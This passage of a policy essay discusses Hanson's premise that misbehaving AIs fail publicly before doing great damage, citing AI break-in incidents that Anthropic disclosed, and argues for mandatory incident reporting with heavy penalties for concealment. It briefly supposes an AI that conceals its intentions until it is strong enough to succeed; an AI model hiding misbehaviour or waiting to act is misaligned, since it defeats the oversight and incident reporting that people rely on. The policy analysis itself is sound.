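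The break-ins support Hanson's premise that misbehaving AIs will sometimes fail in public before they can do enormous damage, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that understands when it is too weak to succeed. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, but a company that expected to owe several billion dollars might not. A law based on Hanson's scheme would probably need to require developers to report such incidents, with penalties for hiding them larger than the damages they hoped to avoid.
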